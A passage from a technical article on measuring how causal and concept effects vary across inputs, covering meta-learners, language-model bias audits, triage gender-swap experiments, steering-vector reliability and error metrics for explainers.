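Another option is the T-learner, which fits a separate regression for each value of the concept and subtracts their predictions. In the example, the regression for reviews that mention a low price would have its own coefficient for luxury goods, so the estimated effect could change sign for those goods without an explicit interaction term.

However, the T-learner can also find variation in the effect that doesn't exist. Künzel and colleagues give an example with ten treated units and many untreated ones, in which the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 1. A straight line is a sensible model for the ten treated units, while the larger group supports a more detailed curve with jumps. The estimated effect is the difference between the two models, so it has jumps too.

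A flexible S-learner can make the opposite mistake. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) notes that the S-learner treats the treatment as one characteristic among many, so the model may miss its effect. *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020) says the S-learner should do well when the conditional effect has a simple form. But it is hard to choose a method in advance on that basis, because we are usually trying to find out how the effect varies. Künzel and colleagues found no method that was best in all their simulations.

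Causal forests estimate effects without first fitting a model of the outcome. They average many decision trees, each of which divides the data into groups with similar effects. In the same simulations, they performed about as well as the S- and T-learners that used ordinary random forests.

Estimates for the groups we care about are worth checking, whatever the method. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that averaging a model's predicted effects within a group may not give that group's real effect, even if the predictions are right on average over the population. The S-learner's +0.125 for luxury goods is an extreme case. To correct a group's average prediction, they subtract part of the difference between it and the group's effect in a randomised experiment. Subtracting all of the difference would overcorrect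 the estimates for small groups, whose experimental results are noisy. For concept effects, edited pairs of inputs from the group could replace the experiment.

### Measuring an effect from fifty answers

With a language model, we can edit each question and measure the effect on that question directly, but only from a limited number of sampled answers. Matton and colleagues developed a method for this to find out whether language models' explanations of their answers mention the concepts that actually influenced those answers.

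The researchers took 30 questions from a benchmark for social bias, each with three possible answers. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, sorted them into categories and wrote the edited versions. Each edit either removed a concept or swapped it between the two people in the question. The researchers collected 50 answers to every version from each of three models, or 14,900 answers per model.

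For each edit, they compare the two distributions of answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) its probability after the edit, the divergence is

sum over all answers y of q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A concept's effect on a question is the average divergence over that concept's edits.

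In the nursing example from the previous section, swapping the candidates' genders lowered one candidate's share of the answers from 74% to 30%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.74) + 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.26) ≈ 0.42. It would also be 0.42 for a candidate whose share rose from 26% to 70%. The divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so averaging it over many questions can't show whether a concept usually helps or harms a group.

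The divergence also depends heavily on the starting probability. A rise from 40% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.08, but a rise from 1% to 21% gives 0.46, although both are rises of 20 percentage points. This makes it hard to compare effects between a question where the model is undecided and one where it almost always gives the same answer.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose who is generally incompetent, and one option is "undetermined".

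| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The tasks they were doing | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Wealth has a large effect on GPT-4o and apparently none on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We shouldn't interpret Claude's divergence of 0.03 as a small real effect, because random variation always pushes a divergence above zero. If the concept had no effect and all three answers to a three-option question were reasonably common, two sets of 50 answers would still give a raw divergence of about 0.04 on average.

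The 0.64 doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o is prejudiced against poor people, either. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. They suggest that safety training makes the model more cautious when a question mentions social identity. When they swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-4o became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. The 0.64 combines these two kinds of edit, so we need the answer distributions to interpret it.

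GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth and always mentioned the tasks, which had almost no effect. Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. For GPT-4o on this question, the correlation is −0.34, but with only three concepts, the 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the same measure of effects but calculates one correlation over the concepts in all questions, so it relies on more points.

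### Borrowing information from other questions

Fifty answers leave a lot of noise, so Matton and colleagues estimate all the effects together in a Bayesian hierarchical model. For each edit, the log-odds of an answer relative to a baseline answer are

log-odds = α + β × (1 if edited, 0 if original)

where α describes the answers to the original question and β is the effect of the edit. They assume that the values of β for all concepts in a category come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The model estimates the standard deviation of this distribution, σ, from the data. A large σ means that concepts in the category tend to have large effects.

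The mean of zero allows effects to go in either direction. If gender influences a model's hiring decisions, it probably does so in many applications, but the edit might favour candidate A in one and candidate B in another. Sharing the mean as well would pull these effects towards each other and could hide the difference in direction.

A simplified calculation shows how the sharing works. If an answer has a probability near 0.5 and there are 50 answers to each version, the measured change in log-odds has a standard error s of about 0.4. If all the distributions are approximately normal, the model multiplies the measured change by σ² / (σ² + s²). The table applies this factor to a measured change of 1.2.

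| σ for the category | Multiplier | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

The same 50 answers can therefore lead to very different estimates, depending on the other concepts in the category. This method, called partial pooling, reduces the average error but pulls estimates for unusual inputs towards what is typical of their category. If identity has almost no effect on 29 questions and a large effect on one, the estimate for that one will be too small. An auditor looking for rare but serious cases should collect more answers to the questions with the largest raw effects. With 200 answers per version and σ = 0.4, the multiplier in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

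Partial pooling also makes effects look less varied than they are. If the true changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the standard error is also 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.57 for the raw measurements and about 0.28 for the pooled estimates. The estimate of σ is a better guide than either to how much the effects vary.

The estimates also depend on the choice of categories. GPT-4o proposed 40 categories for the 30 questions, with fewer than seven concepts in each on average, and Matton and colleagues merged these into three: context, behaviour and identity. Wealth shares a category with race and gender, so its estimated effect in the bake-sale question depends partly on how the model responds to race and gender in other questions. Broad categories were hard to avoid with so few questions, since race appears in only six of them, but a larger dataset would allow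 narrower ones.

### Is there any variation to explain?

Before searching for subgroups, we can test whether the effect varies with any of the recorded characteristics. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Lapenta, Strittmatter and Vergara Merino, 2026) proposes such a test and distinguishes its null hypothesis from two others.

| Null hypothesis | True if everyday and luxury goods both have individual effects of +0.30 and +0.20? |
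|---|---|
| The average effect in each subgroup is zero | No |
| The average effect is the same in every subgroup | Yes |
| Every individual effect is the same | No |

They test the hypothesis in the middle row. A significant effect in one subgroup is not evidence against it, because the effect could be equally large in every subgroup. If the test does not reject the hypothesis, individual effects may still vary for reasons the labels don't capture.

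The test uses the fact that if every subgroup has the same average effect, deviations from that average cancel out however we weight the subgroups. It combines many weightings into a single statistic and uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data, to find how large the statistic would get by chance. Some other methods first train a model to predict each unit's effect, then test whether units with higher predictions have larger effects. These can miss variation that the model failed to learn.

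Lapenta and colleagues designed their test for data in which we see only one outcome per unit. The problem is easier with edited pairs, because we can treat each measured effect as an ordinary observation and test whether the average effect differs between subgroups.

### Searching through many subgroups

We can't tell from a significant result on such a test which subgroups differ, and searching for them can lead to the chance findings that Bi and colleagues warn about. If we test 738 subgroups at the 5% level and none differs from the rest, we should expect about 37 significant results. The largest estimated effects will also be exaggerated. Among 738 independent estimates of an effect that is zero, the highest would typically be about three standard errors above zero.

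One approach is to find subgroups in one set of data and measure their effects in another. In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026) first train a flexible model to predict each unit's effect. They then fit a small decision tree to those predictions, which produces readable subgroups such as women under 35. Finally, they estimate each subgroup's effect on data they didn't use to fit either model. Predicting the effects first adds a step, but it removes some of the noise in the outcomes. When a tree is fit directly to the outcomes, small amounts of noise can produce completely different subgroups.

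Another solution is to test all the subgroups together and set a stricter threshold, so that the chance of even one false finding (the family-wise error rate) stays at 5%. However, this is only useful if the right hypothesis is tested in each subgroup.

### An audit that separates interactions from additive effects

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) argues that many audits of language models are wrong to test whether a model treats a combination of identities differently from either identity alone. Suppose a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to women and 4 more points of depression to Muslims. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference person, further than either identity alone. Such an audit would report this as an intersectional bias, although the effect of being a woman is the same for Muslims as for everyone else.

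Their method, Addis, instead compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects. It fits a regression with no interaction terms, much like the additive S-learner, and measures how far the average answers for a combination are from the regression's prediction. A large distance means the two attributes interact.

To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, Addis creates 2,000 artificial datasets:

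1. Keep the regression's prediction for each person, which preserves the separate effects of every attribute.
2. Flip the sign of each person's residual at random. This cancels any interaction, because the people with a given combination no longer deviate in the same direction.
3. Refit the regression, calculate the distance for every combination and put the distances on a common scale, since small groups vary more.
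4. Record the largest value.

A combination counts as a finding if its standardised distance is larger than 95% of these maxima.

Rahul and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known answers. They compared it with the usual criterion, first using that criterion's standard significance test, which shuffles identities between people, and then using the sign-flipping test above. The false findings in the table come from 150 datasets without interactions. For the last column, they added interactions of known size.

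| Method | Datasets with a false finding | False findings per dataset | Interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, shuffled identities | 100% | 66.1 | 48% |
| Usual criterion, flipped residuals | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% |
| Addis | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% |

Shuffling identities removes their separate effects along with the interactions, so almost any real effect looks significant by comparison. Flipping the residuals fixes this, but the usual criterion still misses interactions that barely change a combination's distance from the average person. The comparison of the interactions found somewhat favours Addis, because the researchers added a pattern that Addis had already detected in real models. When they put the whole interaction into a single questionnaire item, Addis found only 53%, while separate regressions for each item found 97% but also produced many more false findings.

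They then generated 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. They assigned the attributes almost independently, so that a group wouldn't differ from others just because it contained more poor people. Fourteen language models answered 82 personality and mental-health questions about each person. The researchers tested all 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 people shared, leaving out pairs that combined caste with religion.

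On average across the 13 open models, Addis found interactions in 3.0% of the pairs, or 22 of 738. The usual criterion with shuffled identities flagged 7.1%, and only about nine pairs per model appeared in both lists. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation accounted for a third of Addis's findings. For example, all 13 models treated queer transgender people differently than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest, but the differences were small, with a typical model giving them 0.28 fewer points than predicted on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21.

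Many individual findings are less certain. When the researchers repeated the audit on 5 of the models with 5,000 new people, only about half of the flagged pairs were significant again. The smaller sample may explain part of this. The direction of an interaction could also depend on how the prompts were worded. With the original wording, 7 of 12 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than predicted, but only 5 did with one rewording and 1 with another.

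Some interactions may also come from rounding to the answer scale. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2, and each of two attributes adds 0.2. With either attribute alone the score is 2.4, which rounds to 2, but with both it is 2.6, which rounds to 3. The attributes' effects add up exactly on the underlying scale, but rounding makes them interact on the answer scale. On synthetic data with rounded answers, Addis reported a false finding in 20% of datasets, even when the researchers left out false findings on the pairs most affected by rounding. Including those raised the figure to 40%.

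For combinations with too few people, Rahul and colleagues wrote four versions of the same person: one with neither label changed, two with one label changed and one with both changed. The interaction is

(both changed − only the first changed) − (only the second changed − neither changed)

In the main audit, no combination involving caste was significant in more than 4 of the 13 models, and the audit included too few people to test many combinations of caste and class. But changing a rich Brahmin into a poor working-class Dalit, with everything else about the person held fixed, produced a larger interaction in 12 of the 13 models than a comparison pair of small changes in age and class. This interaction was also about as large as the one for queer transgender people.

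## Do effects of opposite sign occur in real models?

Effects of opposite sign occur in real models. When researchers swapped the gender and name in thousands of patient records, at least one language model rated some patients as more urgent and others as less urgent, and these changes were far more frequent than noise can explain. It is harder to show that gender itself, rather than the wording of the edit, caused them. Researchers have also found that the same change to a model's internal activations can shift its output in opposite directions for different inputs, but that is a different kind of intervention from editing the input.

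### Gender swaps in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested whether a patient's gender affects how urgently language models rate a case. They turned records from a Boston hospital into short case descriptions with invented first names. For 9,346 of these, they wrote a second version that changed the patient's gender and used a new name typical of that gender and the patient's race. For example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing, became DeShawn, a man of the same age with the same symptoms and vital signs. Five models rated both versions on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

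A pair flips if its two versions get different ratings. The study reports each model's flip rate and the ratio of flips in one direction to flips in the other, so we can calculate the share of pairs that flipped each way.

| Model | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Difference | All flips | Flips without name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
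| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 | 43.8% | 63.5% |

All five models appear at first to show the cancellation described earlier. Nemotron's ratings differ for almost 44% of the pairs, but the two directions nearly balance. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the difference between the directions is not statistically significant.

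Some of these flips must be noise. To find out how many, Young and Matthews gave Gemini 500 cases twice. Of the 499 usable pairs of ratings, 2 differed (0.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%). They conclude that the flips in all five models exceed random variation, but they ran this test only on Gemini, and on a different hosting service than in the main experiment.

The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the noise for each model. The two versions of a case differ only in name and gender, so removing these and the age should leave two identical texts, and any remaining flips would be noise. The flip rate clearly exceeds this estimate for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, but not for the other three models.

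This estimate is also imperfect, because a case without an age may be harder to rate, which could make the model less consistent than it is on the full text. The researchers used deterministic decoding, so a flip rate of 63.5% is surprisingly high for identical texts, and it would be worth checking that the texts were identical. Running the full cases twice on every model would give a more reliable answer.

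If all of DeepSeek's flips were noise, we would expect about 6% of pairs to flip each way. Instead, 8.2% flipped against the woman and 3.8% against the man. Gender therefore seems to have an effect, even though the total number of flips is no higher than we would expect from noise. We would expect this pattern if being female made many borderline cases seem slightly less urgent. The 3.8% that flipped against the man are not evidence of opposite effects, because noise alone would produce about 6%.

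In Gemini, by contrast, about 630 pairs flipped against the woman and 470 against the man, while the noise estimate is only about 25 each way. The edit must therefore have had opposite effects on different patients. The same is probably true of GPT-4.1-Nano, where the flips in each direction are about twice the noise estimate.

### Is it the gender or the name?

Every swap changed both the name and the gender, so Young and Matthews also changed each one separately for DeepSeek and Gemini. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, works as a placebo edit.

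For DeepSeek, changing only the gender flipped 11.0% of the ratings, and changing only the name flipped 9.9%. The gender change produced 1.57 flips against women for every flip against men, while the name change produced almost equal numbers in the two directions, with a ratio of 1.02. This supports the view that DeepSeek responds to gender, but we can't tell from these figures which individual flips gender caused.

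Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of its ratings and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the gender makes the rating more stable.

A simpler explanation is that they ran these tests on the other hosting service. They collected exactly three new ratings per pair, one for each edit, which suggests that they compared these with the original ratings from the main experiment. All three edits had high flip rates, including 18.0% for the third, which removed the name and gender but kept the age. Switching services would produce this pattern if it changed many ratings by itself.

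We therefore don't have a good placebo for Gemini's main result. Its 11.7% flip rate shows that the combined edit affects patients in opposite ways, but some or all of this could be a response to particular names. To separate the effect of gender from that of particular names, researchers could give each patient several male and several female names on the same service. If one patient's female versions were consistently rated less urgent than the male versions, and another's consistently more urgent, gender would be the likely cause.

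In a further test, Young and Matthews instructed Gemini to ignore demographics. The ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 1.34 to 1.10, which is not significantly different from 1. But the flip rate stayed at 11.7%, with about 6.1% of pairs flipping against the woman and 5.6% against the man. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the instruction had nearly solved the problem, even though changing the name and gender would still change the rating for as many patients as before.

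### Differences between groups of patients

Noise should flip ratings equally often in both directions, so a difference between groups in the ratio of flips against women to flips against men is better evidence of heterogeneity than the flips of individual patients. The table gives this ratio.

| Age of patient | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4.1-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 45–64 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
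| 65 and over | 2.13 | 1.68 |

In both models, the edit works slightly against men among younger patients and clearly against women among older ones. The study doesn't give confidence intervals for these groups. If the three groups are similar in size, the difference between the youngest and oldest patients is too large to be due to chance in either model. But the ratios for the youngest patients could be due to chance, so there is stronger evidence that the effect grows with age than that it changes sign.

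The effect also depends on the patient's complaint. Among DeepSeek's ratings of patients with chest pain, 91 pairs flipped against the woman and 10 against the man, a ratio of 9.1. For psychiatric complaints the ratio was 1.45. Before the experiment, Young and Matthews had predicted that both complaints would show some of the largest disparities. They were wrong about psychiatric complaints, but because they predicted the chest pain result, it is not just the most striking one from a search through many groups.

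These results concern ratings of short written cases, whereas a nurse would also see how the patient looks, breathes and walks. The study didn't test whether any of the flips would have harmed a patient.

### Recolouring cats and dogs

Edits to images can also affect some inputs much more than others. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler trained the same kind of network on three sets of cat and dog photographs. In the first set, all the cats had dark fur and all the dogs had light fur. The colours were reversed in the second set, and fur colour was unrelated to species in the third. They then used an image-editing model to change an animal's fur colour in small steps and recorded the network's output at each step.

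Darkening the fur in a photograph of a light-furred dog changed the predictions of both biased networks in opposite directions, because one had learned that dark animals are cats and the other that they are dogs. The third network kept predicting "dog", though its score for "cat" rose a little. The same edit to the same image can therefore have effects of opposite sign on two models. This is different from an edit having opposite effects on two inputs to one model.

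We can work out how much the effect varies between inputs from a test of explanation methods in the same paper. The researchers used each method to predict whether recolouring an animal would change the network's prediction, and chose the threshold that gave that method the highest accuracy. A high enough threshold makes a method give the same answer for every image, so no method can score lower than the share of the more common outcome. For the network trained on dark cats, a method called LIME scored only 58.6%, so recolouring must have changed the prediction for at least 41% of the images and left it the same for at least another 41%.

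Some of this variation may reflect the animal and fur colour in each original image. The results don't show whether any effects had opposite signs, because Penzel and Denzler measure the average size of the change per step and ignore its direction. They chose this measure partly because an effect could reverse within a single image. For example, a young person's predicted age might rise as their hair turns grey and fall again when it becomes white, since some young people bleach their hair.

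### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to make a behaviour, such as honesty, more likely. They usually calculate it by taking the average activations on examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples without it.

Most early studies reported only the average effect of steering. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report systematically how this effect varies between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. In each question, one answer matches the target behaviour and the other doesn't. They added a steering vector at several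 strengths and measured how the log-odds of the matching answer changed.

The effect varied widely within every dataset, and for some inputs in each one, a stronger push made the matching answer less likely. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. Some of these datasets had two distinct clusters of inputs, one with positive effects and one with negative effects.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes using Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 similar datasets. For each dataset, they calculated seven vectors from training prompts that differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. They tested each vector on 500 new questions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, made public in 2026),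 extends the analysis with the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent replication.

| Inputs | Share that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| All datasets, depending on the training prompt | 29% to 43% |
| Individual datasets | 3% to 50% |
| Six most steerable datasets, depending on the training prompt | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| Six least steerable datasets | About half |

The average effect over all the datasets was positive for every training prompt, so reporting only the averages would have made all seven kinds of vector look successful.

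The researchers read the log-odds directly from the model, so these figures contain no sampling error. But they count every change in the wrong direction, however small. We would also expect a vector unrelated to the behaviour to move about half of the inputs each way. The results for the least steerable datasets may therefore mean that the vector did not capture the behaviour, rather than that the behaviour has opposite effects on different inputs. The wrong-way shifts in the most steerable datasets are more informative, because those vectors clearly work on most inputs.

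### Why steering sometimes backfires

One cause of effects of opposite sign is the answer format. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the matching answer by 0.5, but also raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 1, whatever the question. The log-odds of the matching answer then rise by 1.5 when that answer is "Yes" and fall by 0.5 when it is "No". With equal numbers of each, the average effect is +0.5, but the effects form two separate clusters and are negative for half of the inputs.

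Tan and colleagues found biases like this between "Yes" and "No" and between options A and B. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", while the preferred letter depended on the dataset. These biases appeared even though the researchers had balanced the answer formats in the training examples, which should have prevented the vector from learning to favour one of them. Answer format explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

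Another cause is disagreement among the training examples. The steering vector is the average, over these examples, of the difference between the activations with and without the behaviour. If the difference along some direction is +3 for two-thirds of the examples and −3 for the rest, the average is +1. Adding the vector would then move inputs like the first group towards the behaviour and inputs like the second group away from it.

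Braun and colleagues measured this disagreement using the cosine similarity between each example's difference and the steering vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Datasets with higher similarities had larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better in datasets where the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when a single direction doesn't represent the behaviour well.

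Both measures predict how many inputs in a dataset will move the wrong way, but not which ones. It is also unclear whether making the training examples agree would solve the problem. Braun found that adding instructions to the training prompts made the examples agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors were not clearly better than the others.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied which concepts are suitable for steering. Across 24 pairs of answer categories, steering worked best when the model's output layer, applied to its intermediate activations, already gave the right answer (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91 across five models). This helps in choosing a concept, but not in predicting which inputs will respond in the wrong direction. *IDEEA* (2026) identifies the use of one direction for every input as a central limitation of ordinary steering and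 proposes adapting the direction to the input.

### Steering effects are not individual concept effects

The steering results show that one intervention can have opposite effects on different inputs, but they don't measure the individual concept effect defined earlier, which compares the outputs on two texts. In a steering experiment, the researchers keep the text the same and change the activations directly, possibly to values that no real text would produce.

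Another difference is that the concept in most of these steering datasets is a behaviour of the model, such as whether it agrees to a change in its goals, rather than a property of the input, such as service in a restaurant review. An input "moves the wrong way" when steering shifts the behaviour against the researchers' intention, which may only mean that their vector was a poor one.

Braun provides some evidence for this last possibility. He compared vectors from different training prompts and found that their average effects on whole datasets were strongly correlated, often above 0.8. Their effects on individual inputs were much less consistent, and for one kind of vector these effects correlated negatively with those of many others. One vector could therefore shift the model's response to a question in the intended direction while another shifted it in the opposite direction. This wouldn't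 happen if the response to each input depended only on the concept.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of effect by editing a concept in a set of texts, steering the model along a vector for the same concept on the original texts, and checking whether both effects reverse on the same inputs. Until someone does this, the figure of 29% to 43% shouldn't be used to estimate how often concept effects have the wrong sign.

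### Why restaurant reviews may be different

Reversals are probably much less common when a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. The concept values in *CEBaB* are judgements. For example, "positive noise" means that the diner liked the noise level, not that the restaurant was quiet. A better judgement of one aspect should usually raise the predicted rating. The effects of gender in triage and of a low price in a product review have no such expected direction.

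The average effects of improving an aspect on BERT's predictions, from 0.75 stars for noise to 1.90 for food, fit this expectation. But they don't tell us how many reviews moved the other way. The predictions are whole numbers from one to five, so a single review can rise by at most four stars, and one that falls must fall by at least one. If a share q of the reviews fell, the average effect could be at most

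4 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 4 − 5q

Therefore, q could be as high as 42% when the average is 1.90, and 65% when it is 0.75. The true shares are probably far lower, since reaching these limits would require every remaining review to jump from one star to five. Counting the negative effects among *CEBaB*'s edited pairs would give the true shares.

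## What do input-by-input error metrics reward?

If we have two versions of a text, we can check whether an explainer predicted the change in the model's output. Abraham and colleagues score explainers this way. Their ICaCE-Error is the average distance, over all pairs of texts, between the measured change (the reference effect) and the explainer's prediction:

ICaCE-Error = average of Dist(reference effect, predicted effect)

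They also define an error for the average effect, the CaCE-Error, which averages before measuring the distance:

CaCE-Error = Dist(average reference effect, average predicted effect)

Lower is better for both, but they can rank explainers in opposite orders. Suppose two explainers predict the effect of mentioning a low price in the four product reviews from earlier. Explainer A always predicts 0, while Explainer B predicts +0.35 for everyday goods and −0.15 for luxury goods.

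| Review | Actual effect | A's prediction | B's prediction | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing-up liquid | +0.30 | 0 | +0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Phone charger | +0.20 | 0 | +0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Handbag | −0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Perfume | −0.20 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A's average-effect error is 0, but its mean individual error is 0.25. B's predictions are all too high, so its errors don't cancel and it scores 0.10 on both metrics. A is better if we only want the average, but to know what a low price does to the handbag review, we should use B.

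A good individual score guarantees a fairly good average. If we measure both errors by absolute or L2 distance, the average-effect error can't be larger than the mean individual error, because averaging can cancel errors but not increase them. The reverse isn't true, as A shows.

Researchers who study treatment effects use a similar pair of scores. Their individual score is PEHE (precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects). *GeoACE* (Haghpanah Jahromi, Taheri and Azimifar, 2026) reports its square root alongside the absolute error of the average effect. *Composable Causality* (2026) uses PEHE for its main results because PEHE captures heterogeneity, and puts the average-effect error in supplementary tables.

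However, the name PEHE is used for two different measures. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) defines it as the expected squared error in estimating the conditional effect, meaning the effect given a unit's recorded characteristics. *Composable Causality* compares estimates with the exact effect on each simulated unit. An estimator that estimated every conditional effect perfectly would score 0 under the 2016 definition, but not in the simulation if effects also varied between units with the same recorded characteristics.

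### Why the ranking reverses

The reversal is easiest to explain with squared errors. Let d be the predicted effect minus the actual effect for one input. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The average of d is the average prediction minus the average effect. The mean squared individual error is therefore the squared error of the average plus the variance of d.

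| Explainer | Squared error of the average | Variance of the differences | Mean squared individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0650 | 0.0650 |
| B | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The average-effect error ignores the variance, where A does badly. An explainer that gives the same answer for every input can't reduce this variance, because subtracting each effect from the same number doesn't change their spread. The best constant answer is the average effect, whose mean squared error equals the variance of the effects, here 0.065.

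B's mean squared error is 19% of the variance in the effects, so B accounts for 81% of that variance. This comparison is useful because a low error alone may only mean that the concept has nearly the same effect on every input, in which case a constant answer would also have a low error.

Noise in the reference effects raises the error of every explainer, including a perfect one. If the noise is unrelated to the predictions and averages zero, its variance adds to the mean squared error. As calculated earlier, a measured effect can have a standard error of 0.1 with 50 sampled answers per version, which is a variance of 0.01. The mean squared error would then be 0.01 for a perfect explainer, 0.0225 for B and 0.075 for A.

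If we don't square the errors, noise in the references mostly raises the measured error of good explainers. With normally distributed noise of the same size, the mean individual error rises from 0 to about 0.08 for a perfect explainer and from 0.10 to about 0.12 for B, but stays at about 0.25 for A. Noisy references therefore make good explainers look more alike than they are. An explainer that edits texts in the same way as the people who wrote the references shares some of their errors, so it can have a lower measured error than the perfect explainer.

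*CEBaB* contains some data for estimating the floor. It has two separate edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and an editing goal. Abraham and colleagues found that the human star ratings within most of these pairs differ by at most one star. To estimate the floor for a particular classifier, we could run it on both edits in each pair and take half the average squared difference between its two outputs, which would estimate the variance due to wording.

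### Three distances

The effects in the four reviews are single numbers, but a classifier's output usually has an entry for each class, so we need a distance between vectors to compare effects. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Let r be the reference effect, p the predicted effect, and ‖r‖ the length of r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

- L2 distance: ‖r − p‖
- Cosine distance: 1 − (r · p) / (‖r‖ × ‖p‖)
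- Norm difference: the absolute value of ‖r‖ − ‖p‖

The L2 distance depends on both the size and the direction of the prediction. Cosine distance depends only on direction. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The norm difference depends only on size.

In the first example of a concept effect, better service changed the probabilities of one to five stars by (−0.04, −0.06, −0.10, −0.05, +0.25). This vector has a length of 0.28. The table shows scores for five possible predictions of it.

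| Prediction | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right direction, half the size | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Right direction, 1% of the size | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Opposite direction, 1% of the size | 0.29 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Opposite direction, right size | 0.57 | 2 | 0 |

Each distance misses some errors. The norm difference ignores direction, so a prediction of the right size gets a perfect score even if every sign is wrong. Cosine distance ignores size, so a prediction can be a hundred times too small and still get a perfect score. The L2 distance barely distinguishes two tiny predictions that point in opposite directions, and an explainer can keep its L2 error close to the size of the true effect by predicting effects near zero.

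A prediction of 0 can be hard to beat on L2 distance. If a prediction has the same norm as the true effect r, its squared L2 distance is 2 × ‖r‖² × its cosine distance, so it beats a prediction of 0 only if its cosine distance is below 0.5. When the direction of the effect is uncertain, shrinking an explainer's predictions can often improve its L2 score.

Cosine distance is also unstable when effects are tiny. If better service raises the probability of a good rating by 0.001 and the explainer predicts a fall of 0.001, the cosine distance is 2, although the mistake doesn't matter. With two classes, an effect has only two possible directions, so half the average cosine distance is the share of predictions with the wrong sign.

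This seems to matter in *CEBaB*'s two-class results for BERT. The baseline that uses another diner's review with matching labels has an L2 error of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the S-learner, the regression on concept labels. But its cosine error is higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.66, so it predicts the wrong sign for about 37% of the pairs. Its L2 error is probably lower despite these mistakes because many of them concern effects close to zero.

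### A tie between TCAV and the S-learner

The choice of distance matters even more for BERT with three classes of rating: negative, neutral and positive.

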